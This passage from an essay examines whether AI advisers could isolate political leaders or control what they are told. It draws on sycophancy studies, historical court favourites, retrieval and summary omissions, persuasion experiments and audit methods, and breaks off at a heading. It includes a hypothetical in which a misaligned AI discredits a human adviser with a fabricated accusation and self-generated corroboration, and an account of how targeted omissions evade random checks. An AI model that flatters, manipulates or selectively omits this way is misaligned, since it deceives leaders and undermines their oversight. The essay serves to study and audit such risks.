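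*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports similar results on political questions. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. A leader who chooses the adviser that seems most neutral, in order to avoid slanted advice, may therefore choose a flatterer.

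Neither study followed people for months to see whether they consulted their friends or colleagues less, which is what isolation would mean in an office. The participants were not leaders, either. A head of government may already have many human flatterers, and an AI adviser should be compared with them. Someone surrounded by people who want promotion might hear more disagreement from a mildly sycophantic model than from their whole private office.

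### Why presidents discount dissent

Presidents' own behaviour can leave them surrounded by people who agree with them. Some of the people around a president do want to sabotage the administration, perhaps to help another faction, so a president has to watch for disloyalty and discourage it, but an honest objection can look much like sabotage. Presidents have also won a long series of contests to reach office. Luck probably played a large part, but winning also required confidence and a willingness to press on when others had doubts, so it's natural for them to treat the next warning as one more doubt to overcome.

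Presidents can still accept a correction on a plain matter of fact. If an aide reports that a bridge has closed, somebody can go and look. But many of the most important objections are about how voters, allies or enemies will react, and a president can't tell from the facts alone how seriously to take those objections. The president then has to judge the person who raised the objection, and loyalty is an obvious criterion.

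A president who discounts unwelcome judgements from people may also discount them from software, which is a reason to expect less of AI advisers, even very capable and honest ones. The president might suspect that the company that made the software, or the official who set it up, belongs to the other side. Politics also often demands a choice between truthfulness and loyalty. An adviser that never lies would be awkward for a political office if a journalist asked it whether the president is too old for the job, so the office may want one that will cover up. It is not obvious how a developer could write rules that suit both the office and the public.

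These observations rest largely on hostile books about the Biden and Trump presidencies, and those books may exaggerate. On the other hand, an AI adviser has no post to lose and no rival to promote, so a president might find its criticism easier to accept than a colleague's. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the president.

### Whether a model can be made to disagree

One reply is that sycophancy is a training fault that developers can correct. In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had begun to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was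 slightly off, but the standard evaluations and user trials looked good, and OpenAI released the update.

Later training reduced the problem. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to questions designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company ran this test itself, and a short test doesn't measure how a model behaves after months with the same powerful user. Many users found GPT-5 cold and asked for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. They may have missed its warmth more than its flattery, but a developer whose customers enjoy both has a reason to be careful about removing either.

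An office can also instruct its AI adviser to disagree. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeable chatbots challenged people and made them less certain. But a general request for objectivity may not be enough. In AlgorithmWatch's test, such a request did not stop a model's answer from changing with the politician's party.

Disagreement is also useful only if it is more common when the leader is wrong. Suppose 10 of a minister's 100 plans are bad. If the adviser objects to all 100, the minister learns nothing from an objection, because the plan still has a 10% chance of being bad. If it objects to 8 of the 10 bad plans and 9 of the 90 good ones, a plan it objects to has an 8 in 17 chance of being bad, or about 47%. An adviser told to argue with everything is closer to the first case, and the minister will soon learn to skip its objections.

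Software does have one advantage over a human critic, because a leader can ask it for criticism in private without losing anyone's respect. Genealogies of Modernity's *Steering Clear of Sycophants* recalls Machiavelli's warning that a prince can stop flattery only by letting people know that the truth does not offend him, but that people lose respect for him if everyone may tell him the truth. The essay nevertheless concludes that wise counsel can come only from human beings, because wisdom grows out of having a body, a culture and a limited life. That may be right about wisdom, but a leader could still benefit from software that points out a mistake in a budget.

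Developers and offices can probably make an AI adviser franker than many courtiers, but they cannot make the leader choose the frank version or keep using it. The leaders least likely to choose it are those who need it most, so an assessor should look at the leader's habits as well as the model's behaviour.

### What to look for

A good first step is to list, from the leader's diary, everyone who saw the leader alone in the six months before the office adopted the system, and in the same months a year later. A fall in the total means little if routine briefings account for it. It is more worrying if the missing people used to object or had their own sources of information. If several such people still see the leader every week, that is strong evidence against isolation, however much time the leader spends with the system. Elections and reshuffles also change who gets a meeting, so a similar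 office without the system would make a useful comparison.

The assessor should then count dissenting memos, in which officials advise against what the leader plans to do. It helps to record separately how many were written, how many reached the leader and how many were answered. If officials write as often as before but the answers stop, the leader has probably stopped listening. If they write less, the assessor should ask them in confidence why. They may think the memos have become pointless, or they may be showing their drafts to the AI adviser first and dropping the ones it predicts the leader will dislike.

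The assessor can test the adviser by giving it the same plans twice, once as the leader's and once as a rival's, and including some plans with known faults. If the adviser finds the faults only when the plans are presented as the rival's, it is flattering the leader. If it finds them both times and raises few objections to the sound plans, it is a useful critic, and the assessor can check whether the leader ever changes a plan because of its criticism.

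Finally, the assessor should check whether anyone could do what Antonia is supposed to have done. At least one person whom the leader trusts, and who does not rely on the system, should be able to warn the leader within a day without going through the adviser or the staff who run it. The office can test this with a harmless message. If the message reaches the leader in the AI adviser's morning summary, the test has failed.

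## Does the adviser control what the ruler is told?

A ruler who sees plenty of people may still know little about the country, because most of what a government learns arrives on paper. Somebody has to choose which papers the ruler reads and shorten the rest, and the ruler can check only part of that work. The verification gap is the difference between what an adviser reports and what the principal can check. If a mayor reads that the town hall clock has stopped, she can look out of the window, so there is almost no gap. If she reads that 4,000 letters about a new bus route were mostly favourable, she would have to read many of them to check.

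Niu argues that power tends to move to whoever works inside this gap, and calls the result the Chancellor Trap. The ruler keeps the right to decide, while the people or systems that select, order and draft the papers gain the practical ability to govern. Nobody has to rebel or even lie, because a ruler with too much to read has good reason to accept a well-prepared file. Niu bases the argument on three cases in Chinese history and pairs each with part of an AI system, though some pairs fit much better than others.

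### The deer that Zhao Gao called a horse

Zhao Gao was chancellor to the second emperor of the Qin dynasty. In 207 BC he was planning a revolt and wanted to know whether the court would resist. According to the historian Sima Qian, he presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some kept silent, some said it was a horse to please Zhao Gao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who said it was a deer, and after that the whole court feared him.

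The emperor could see the animal for himself, so the test did not depend on deceiving him. The officials learned from it that they would be punished for answering honestly, and the emperor relied on them for honest reports about everything he could not see. Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Qin, so he may have passed on a hostile legend.

Niu compares Zhao Gao's prosecutions with training on human approval, since both make unwelcome answers rarer, but the match is loose. Zhao Gao terrorised people who knew the truth, whereas a reward signal only changes which answers a model tends to give. He also made officials say what suited him, while training on approval favours what suits the listener, which is closer to ordinary flattery. And training a model does not silence the officials, who can still tell the ruler that the animal is a deer.

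Superiors could frighten officials by using software to watch them. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) describes how the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the second Trump administration, asked federal employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. He points out that the same technology could be used to look for loyalty or dissent, though he has also said he does not know how far the department got. An official who expects software to score her memos for loyalty has much the same reason to keep quiet as the officials at the Qin court did. But she would be afraid of whoever reads the scores, so the person in Zhao Gao's position would be the human ruler or minister using the AI.

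### Which reports arrive first

After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry orders to their commanders faster than the regular bureaucracy could. These messengers became known as commissioners for privy affairs, and over time they gained the authority to present some reports to the emperor before others. Niu imagines a report of famine that reaches the emperor only after he has approved a military campaign. Nobody has falsified the report, but it can no longer affect the decision.

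Niu's counterpart is retrieval, the step that decides which passages reach the language model. Many systems turn the question and each passage into a long list of numbers, q and d, which place texts of similar meaning close together. The software then ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the question:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a minister asks whether a flood barrier is ready, and the system passes on the ten highest-scoring passages. These are nine progress reports and a press release, all of which closely resemble the question. An engineer's note about corroded hinges ranks eleventh, so the system leaves it out, and the minister reads a confident answer with ten references.

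The score measures resemblance, which is often a fair guide to importance but can fail badly. A question written on the assumption that the barrier is nearly finished will tend to match documents written on the same assumption, so documents that agree with the person asking can rank higher. The commissioners, by contrast, knew what they were delaying and could do it on purpose. They also had other sources of power, since Tang eunuchs came to command palace troops. The software's selections are easier to check, because an office can set it to record every ranking. An investigator can later see that the hinges came eleventh, whereas a Tang emperor had no such record of what his commissioners had held back.

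Material can also be lost before any ranking. Lojo, in *AI Document Summaries*, lists examples from Google's documentation. One Google service reads only the first sheet of a spreadsheet, and Google's notebook tool does not import footnotes or comments from Google files. An official may put bad news in a footnote in good faith and never learn that the minister's AI adviser could not read it.

### When the draft becomes the decision

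In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister and took over its work himself. It was too much for one person, and the Grand Secretariat developed to help. Its secretaries read the incoming papers and attached a slip with a proposed reply to each. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write a different answer. Approving a draft took a few brushstrokes, while rejecting it meant reviewing the case and composing a new reply, so in Niu's account the draft effectively became the decision.

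This is the best match of the three, because the same difference in effort exists when an official approves an AI draft with one click. If approval takes a minute and working through the file takes an hour, a minister can approve 60 files in the time it takes to examine one. Fluent prose and correct formatting make the problem harder to notice because they look like signs of careful work. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented, and discovering this would have required looking up each one. Retrieval helps with such mistakes but has not eliminated them. Niu cites a 2024 test in which legal research tools that used retrieval still included invented or unsupported material in about 17% to 33% of their answers.

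The comparison is imperfect. The secretaries did not control the whole process, since palace eunuchs often applied the red ink on the emperor's behalf. More importantly, a modern AI user can get three drafts with three different conclusions within a minute, so rejecting a draft is easier than it was for a Ming emperor. This helps less if all three drafts rest on the same incomplete set of documents, because they would all leave out the same information.

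### Niu's statistical test

Niu also looked for signs of the trap in data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu reasoned that governments with more digital procedures might deal with AI failures internally, so that fewer became public. Niu measured digital procedures with a United Nations index of online government services, and public failures with the AI Incident Database, which draws on media and other public reports. Niu then compared each country with itself over time, allowed for a general trend, and tested whether a higher index in one year went with a lower chance of any recorded incident in the next.

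A higher score on the index went with a lower chance of a recorded incident, but the evidence is weak. The coefficient was −1.004 with a standard error of 0.498, from 80 observations. If the index keeps its usual scale from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that chance. With only ten countries, the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A second version of the analysis reached the 5% level, but it could use only six countries, because the other four had incidents in every year or in none. The index also had no clear relationship with the rate of incidents.

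Safer government would produce the same pattern, as Niu acknowledges, because a government's public record is clean whether it prevents failures or hides them. The two measures are also only loosely related to whether an adviser controls what the ruler is told. A country can put its tax forms online without giving ministers an AI adviser, and the incident database includes failures of private companies' products.

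Niu replies that officials have stayed silent about harm before. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to score the risk of childcare benefit applications, and it counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in theory review each file, but in practice they treated families according to the score. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to claim debts from welfare recipients, who then had to prove the claims wrong. Both countries scored highly for digital government, and both scandals took years to come out. These cases show that an absence of reported harm can be misleading, but not how often it is. Neither system was a language model advising a leader, so it makes more sense to look at what AI summaries leave out.

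### Errors and omissions in AI summaries

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a reader can check a false statement against its source, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to check. Every sentence may be accurate while the summary lacks the one condition that should change the decision. Hospitals increasingly use AI to draft summaries of patients' records, and evaluations in medicine have found omissions to be the most common failure, according to Lin (2026) in *OmitEHR*.

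The closest evidence from government comes from the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reported that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case in a pilot and that the department saw no effect on the quality of decisions. But according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The finding on quality therefore applies to summaries that people had already checked. Even with these checks, 23% of users were not fully confident in the information.

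The department began using the tool in live cases in April 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries it checked (about 22%) had failed. The department has not published its marking form, so it is hard to know why this rate differs from the 9%. Applicants may correct the interview record but may not see the summary, which is what the official reads. If the summary leaves out a second arrest, the applicant is the person most likely to notice but has no chance to point it out. The official can open the transcript, but reading all of it would use up the time the tool saves.

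AI products for the general public also make frequent errors. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. The EBU, the association of public broadcasters that coordinated the study, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and that poor sourcing was the biggest cause. On the BBC's own questions, the share had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier study. Newer models have probably improved further, but they still make errors. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis in which the cited source did not support about one claim in nine.

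A reader's own knowledge may not be much protection against a misleading summary. The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which people watched a video and then read a summary of it. Later, 83.6% of those given an accurate summary answered correctly about what they had seen, compared with 44.8% of those given a misleading one. A minister who attended a meeting could perhaps come to remember the AI's version of it. The researchers also found that AI summaries left out 51.6% of the central details on average, but this figure is weak evidence about office work because describing a video is a different task from summarising a report. The summaries covered two short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian, and SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory*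 (2026) notes that 19 of the 20 failed to mention the collision.

Errors in summaries are less worrying when they don't consistently favour one side. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often a model's summary changed the tone of its source, for example from neutral to negative. Most of the models tested did this in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model did it in 34.5%. In news interviews, summaries turned neutral passages negative about as often as they turned negative passages neutral. These were older models, and the result looks more like random error than a consistent slant. The average could still hide slants on particular subjects, if they run in opposite directions and cancel out.

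### How many items someone would have to check

An office can look for omissions by drawing items at random from the original documents and checking whether each one reached the leader. Drawing statements from the summary would not work, since the missing items are not there. If the adviser omits a share p of the relevant items, the chance that n checks catch at least one omission is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

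The table uses invented omission rates and assumes that each check takes two minutes.

| Relevant items omitted | Items checked | Chance of catching an omission | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 35 | 51% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 95% | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35 | 3% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 95% | 100 hours |

An office could manage five hours a month, but a hundred would take most of one person's working time. These figures are also too low unless the reviewer recognises every omission. If omissions occur at a rate of 1 in 50, a reviewer who notices only half of them would need 299 checks, rather than 149, for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

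Omitting 1 in 1,000 items is usually harmless when the errors are careless, since most of the missing items will be trivial, but the same rate can be dangerous when the omissions are targeted. Suppose 5,000 items reach a governor's office in a year, 50 of them concern a harbour, and the adviser leaves out only five, all of them engineers' warnings about the harbour wall. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, and a reviewer who checked 35 items at random would still have about a 3% chance of catching an omission. Checking 20 of the 50 harbour items would raise that chance to about 93%, but the reviewer usually does not know which subject to choose.

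Careless errors also give more warning. An adviser that drops items at random will drop some that people notice, such as the time of a meeting, and they will start to check its other work. An adviser that is wrong only about the harbour will pass almost every check, and each pass gives the office more reason to trust it. Each omission may also have a plausible excuse: one report was old, another repeated an earlier one, and a third was only a draft. A reviewer would have to see all five together to notice that they point the same way.

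A bias in the adviser's training could produce the same pattern without any intent. There seems to be no documented case of a government's AI adviser consistently leaving out one side's evidence, though such a case would be hard to find for the reasons above. Human officials also omit things, sometimes to protect themselves, so an office should run the same checks on human-written briefings before concluding that AI has made matters worse.

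### When AI lets a ruler read past officials

Officials can hide a great deal from a ruler who cannot easily check what they report, and AI could help the ruler find it. Without AI, a president who wants to know about cracked dams has to ask the heads of several agencies, who may have reasons to play the matter down. An AI system with access to the files could search every inspection report from the past ten years in an afternoon, which would weaken the officials' control over what the president hears.

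Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the US Department of Justice, thinks AI could greatly strengthen the president's control of the executive branch. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory hold that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein argues that the real obstacle has been practical, because one person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. President Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. The legal obstacles may also be shrinking, because the Supreme Court has decided the *Slaughter* case since Rozenshtein's lecture. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) says the Court arguably endorsed a very strong version of the theory.

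Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would send it their memos and proposals, and it would compare them with what the president would probably want, including on matters the president had never considered, such as permits to build on wetlands. White House staff would show the president a sample of its rulings and correct the model where it had gone wrong.

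In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith questioned Rozenshtein about this. He doubted that training could capture a president's wishes, especially when they change, and that the US government was competent to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein replied that the system need not be perfect, but only follow the president's wishes better than the present chain of human subordinates does, and that even a 10% increase in presidential power would matter. This is a fair answer to the point about accuracy, but it does less to answer Goldsmith's other objection, that officials who argue over a decision often bring up facts the president did not know. A model trained on what the president has already said cannot supply those facts, and officials who have to satisfy it may stop collecting them.

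The plan would also create a new verification gap. A president who has no opinion about wetland permits would accept a ruling either way, so the model's lean decides the matter. The safeguard is that the president reviews a sample of rulings, but the same arithmetic applies as before. If 1 ruling in 50 departs from what the president would want, a sample of 35 has about a 51% chance of including a bad one, and the president would still have to recognise it. Rozenshtein's system could strengthen the president's control over the bureaucracy while also giving the model more control over what counts as the president's view.

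In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, thinks the greater change would come from sending information up to a single system that advises the president. DiNapoli proposes separate AI agents for subjects such as defence and finance, each with its own store of data, which the president would consult through one screen. If one agent invented a fact about an enemy's army, the error may never reach the others, and separate records would show which agent had made it. This is a sensible protection against error, but the system behind the screen would still have to choose which agents' findings the president sees first, as the Tang commissioners did with reports to the throne.

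Lawmakers have gatekeepers too. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that a legislator who drafts bills with a trustworthy AI tool under his control may be better off than one who relies on lobbyists. That seems right if he really does control the tool, because a lobbyist's draft would favour a client.

How much an AI adviser controls what the ruler is told depends largely on whether it supplements the officials or replaces them. Suppose officials leave out 10% of the bad news and an AI that reads the original files leaves out 5%. If their omissions are independent, a ruler who reads both accounts misses 0.5%. A ruler who dismisses the officials misses 5%. That is better than 10%, but the ruler no longer has a second account that might reveal an omission. If the AI reads only the officials' reports, it cannot restore anything they left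 out, and the ruler misses at least 10%.

### What to request

For a sample of important briefings, the assessor should ask for the retrieval logs, which should record the question, the documents in the store at the time, the passages the software found, their ranking, and which of them reached the model. The model's instructions on what to include in a summary matter just as much. The Home Office has refused to disclose its instructions for the asylum tool, according to the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. An office that can produce neither record has no good way to discover a slant, and this counts as evidence of control by the adviser.

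The assessor should also ask for a list of what was left out, with a reason for each item, as Niu recommends, and sort the items by whether the leader would have welcomed them. Suppose half of the relevant items in the original files were unwelcome. If the adviser omitted 40 relevant items and 20 were unwelcome, it was probably careless. If 36 were unwelcome, it is favouring good news, even if each omission has a reasonable excuse. The same method can show whether omissions favour a particular company, region or policy.

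Software can help to compile this list. Lin's system was trained on summaries that doctors wrote before language models were common. It learned which sentences they tended to keep, and it flags sentences of that kind that an AI summary leaves out. It costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. A ministry could train something similar on its old briefings, though it would miss any danger that past officials had also ignored. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source, such as a sum of money, and measure whether the existing summary becomes less probable as a summary of the altered text. If the probability hardly changes, the summary may not be based on that fact. The method is sensitive to wording, so its results are better used as a reason to check the summary than as proof of an omission.

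Logs and lists cover only what entered the store. The office can look for what never entered it by sending some summaries back to the people who wrote the original reports and asking what is missing. They know what they meant to say and can answer in minutes. The leader also needs to receive some documents whole, by a second route that bypasses the adviser. A handful chosen at random each week would be enough, plus anything an inspector or auditor marks as urgent.

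The assessor can test both routes by asking specialists to name 20 recent facts that the leader ought to know, then finding out how many reached the leader and by which route. If most did, and some that the adviser left out came by the second route, the adviser does not control what the leader is told. If the leader knows only the facts in the adviser's summaries, the second route is not working, however many documents the office sends along it.

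## Can the ruler judge the advice?

A ruler may receive every relevant fact and still not know whether a recommendation follows from them. An adviser could send a governor the complete engineering study for a flood barrier, but she would need to know some hydraulics to tell whether the barrier was high enough. If she cannot follow the reasoning, she has to judge the adviser instead, from past results or other experts' opinions.

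Rulers with favourites differed greatly in whether they judged advice and how well. The Tianqi emperor of China seems hardly to have tried, while Louis XIII of France probably judged it quite well and deliberately left the detail to Richelieu.

### The Tianqi emperor and Wei Zhongxian

Zhu Youjiao became the Tianqi emperor in 1620, at about fifteen. Wei Zhongxian, a palace eunuch, had served meals to the boy and his mother since the boy was a baby. After she died in 1619, the boy treated Wei and his own old nurse almost as parents. The emperor preferred carpentry to government. He made Wei one of the eunuchs who approved draft replies in red ink on his behalf. By 1625 Wei also ran the Eastern Depot, a police force of more than a thousand men.

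Wei could not read, and he probably won few policy arguments against the scholars at court. He did not need to win them, because the emperor was not comparing Wei's arguments with theirs.

Complaints about Wei did reach the emperor. In 1622 an official asked him to remove Wei from the palace, and in 1624 another, Yang Lian, accused Wei of 24 crimes. Yang had made up some of the charges, so even a diligent emperor would have had to work out which to believe. The emperor kept Wei, and the next year the head of the palace prison arrested Yang and five other leaders of the Donglin, a movement of reforming scholars. All six died after torture.

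When the emperor died in 1627, his younger brother succeeded him and asked officials for evidence against Wei. More than a hundred sent denunciations. Within ten weeks the new emperor had ordered Wei into exile, and Wei hanged himself on the way. The adviser and the court had not changed, which suggests that Wei's power had depended on the ruler. But the new emperor had no childhood attachment to Wei and may have wanted to be rid of him whatever the evidence showed. Donglin sympathisers also wrote part of the record, and it suited them to portray the old emperor as idle and the eunuch as wicked.

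### Louis XIII and Richelieu

Many historians now think better of Louis XIII than his portrayal in nineteenth-century fiction would suggest. Victor Hugo's play *Marion Delorme* (1831) showed him as a figurehead and Richelieu as the real ruler, and Dumas's *The Three Musketeers* spread much the same picture (History Today, *Cardinal Richelieu*). Moote, in *Louis XIII, the Just*, argues that the king did much to shape his people's future. He seized power from his mother at fifteen (Schneider, *Louis XIII (France)*). In 1624 he appointed Richelieu to his council, although the cardinal was his mother's protégé and people associated him with a pro-Habsburg policy that the king later rejected.

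Judging by the policies at stake, Louis's decision to keep Richelieu on the Day of Dupes looks more like a result of Richelieu's influence than of his control. Michel de Marillac, the keeper of the seals, wanted reform at home and peace with the other Catholic powers. Richelieu wanted to keep a French garrison at Pinerolo, at the foot of the Alps, which made war with the Habsburgs likely. Louis knew both programmes, chose Richelieu's and dismissed Marillac. To make that choice, he had to understand roughly what he would have to give up under each policy and know which he preferred, but he did not need to master military supply.

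A ruler delegates knowingly if he decides which matters to hand over, has some way of telling whether they are going well, and could take them back. Louis seems to have done this. History Learning Site, a popular introduction, says he knew he could not grasp the detail of government and kept the final decision on policy for himself. The Tianqi emperor handed over nearly everything and had either no way of telling how it was going or no interest in finding out.

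The case for Louis as a judge of advice has weak points. Schneider writes that Richelieu studied the king's personality and learned how to coax him. When Richelieu died in 1642, the keeper of the king's wardrobe reported that Louis was "much relieved and delighted to be rid of him". Louis had evidently kept a minister he disliked, perhaps because he valued Richelieu's work or perhaps because he did not dare to dismiss him.

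Louis may also have found it harder to judge the ministry as a whole than to judge any single proposal. *The End of Richelieu* (Gregory, 2012) argues that the cardinal governed as the leader of one faction, and that his aggression towards other great nobles drove them into revolts that nearly toppled him more than once. Voltaire, guessing a century later, suspected him of wanting war with Spain to make himself necessary. Whether or not Voltaire was right, an adviser could cause some of the emergencies that make the adviser useful. An office might see a mild version of this if its AI system produced so many long papers that only an AI system could summarise them.

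### When the adviser is far ahead

The Tianqi emperor could not judge Wei's work because he paid it so little attention. Wei had no great expertise, and an emperor who spent a few mornings a week on the papers might well have caught him. Some rulers even preferred less able ministers. With AI, a leader can work as hard as ever and still lose the ability to judge the advice, because the system has improved. That ability depends on the gap between the leader's knowledge and the system's, which can open in one field while the leader remains a good judge in others.

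Suppose a minister faces 100 yes-or-no decisions, and her own judgement would be right on 80 of them. Her adviser is right on 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 38 decisions, and she will be right on 24 of those, so she should usually trust herself. If her adviser is instead right on 95, they will disagree on about 23 decisions, and she will be right on only 4 of those. She is as competent as before, but overruling the adviser is now usually a mistake. Her best policy is to accept all of the adviser's recommendations, and doing so makes her more reliant on the adviser.

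This calculation assumes the adviser's mistakes are accidental. Suppose training had left the system biased about harbour contracts. Its bad recommendations there would be among the few cases where she was right to disagree, but she would have learned from all the others to ignore her doubts. Deferring can improve her decisions on average and still remove the check that would have caught the bias.

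AI systems are further ahead on some tasks than on others. Software helped the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, for example, while ChatGPT made the executives' share-price forecasts worse. AI also still makes elementary mistakes. In Britain, a police force that wanted to keep Israeli football fans away from a match cited an earlier visit by their team that had never taken place. AI had invented it, and the local police chief left his post after the affair.

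Anyone could have caught that mistake by looking up the fixture, so it was a failure to check rather than an inability to judge. Judging advice is harder when a system usually beats the staff and its rare failures are ones they would not recognise. There seems to be no good study comparing AI recommendations with those of senior officials on real policy decisions whose results are known. There is better evidence on AI persuasion, which bears on how well people judge what an AI tells them.

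### The persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each group's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

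Every group of human persuaders except the random laypeople had a strong reason to try hard, because its best members could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues for everybody.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
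| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The tool did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI's lead in that row comes from the second experiment alone, so it is not exactly comparable with the other rows. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

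The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Participants were almost completely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is the finding that matters most for a ruler's judgement. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Knowing more about the issue beforehand gave limited protection, since the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the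 less informed.

The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also become undetectable.

A leader's relationship with an adviser differs from these conversations in ways that could weaken or strengthen the AI's influence. The participants were talking to strangers about policies they did not have to carry out. A minister knows that the adviser is software, has staff who can object, and may suffer if the policy fails, all of which should make her harder to persuade. The human experts might also have done better face to face, or with people who already trusted them, as a minister's old colleagues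 could. But the minister may consult the system every day, so an effect that fades within months could be renewed before it disappears. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations do this. The study also asked the AI to argue for a fixed position, whereas a minister normally asks for help in reaching one.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can't reliably judge for themselves whether an AI's argument is sound, at least within a quarter of an hour, but weak evidence that an AI adviser could talk an experienced leader into a policy she opposed.

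### Rushing and Roger on deference

An adviser may not need much persuasive skill if the leader already has good reasons to defer. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), Cody Rushing imagines a politician whose AI adviser wants him to distrust a long-serving human adviser. The AI makes an accusation against the human adviser in its usual helpful tone. A think tank report and many letters from constituents seem to confirm it, but both trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, he gets the weakest arguments available. He also remembers that his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs after he ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill.

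Rushing assumes the worst about the system's aims and about how well its developer can correct them. He is also writing about an AI far more capable than today's, one that does every remote job better than people can.

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, replied that he expected such advisers to resemble human technical advisers. Those advisers are often biased, for example exaggerating the dangers their own field studies, and politicians trust them too much or too little. This is a real problem, but democracies have survived it. Roger expected them to survive AI advisers too, unless leaders had to defer on a massive scale because events had become too hard to understand, even with help from rival advisers, and the simple default choices had become catastrophic. He also doubted that developers would leave their systems free to give any answer on the biggest questions.

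Rushing answered that the AI would be an assistant as well as a technical adviser, and would filter what the leader read by summarising documents and conversations. A biased human expert reaches a few politicians, who still mostly judge for themselves whether the expert is right, whereas an AI could reach many decision-makers and do part of that judging for them. When Roger asked what catastrophic thing the AI might persuade people of, Rushing had no particular guess, but suggested that many smaller decisions could add up to a disaster.

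Rushing and Roger disagreed less by the end. Rushing said that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, since much of its influence would come from its control of information and the trust it had earned by being useful. Roger agreed that people would probably be strongly tempted to defer to systems that capable on every strategic question. He thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this, because the cause would be the AI's competence. They still seemed to disagree about how far developers could limit the damage.

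Using Roger's point about default choices, an office can check today whether it could bear the result of refusing a proposal. A minister who does not understand a proposal to reorganise a museum can leave the museum as it is and lose very little. But if she does not understand a proposal for stopping a run on the banks, doing nothing may be the worst option. A leader who cannot judge the advice can still refuse it safely when the default is bearable, which is probably true of most decisions in most offices. Rushing is more persuasive about the rest, particularly if the same system also tells the minister how bad the default would be.

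### Asking for predictions that someone can score

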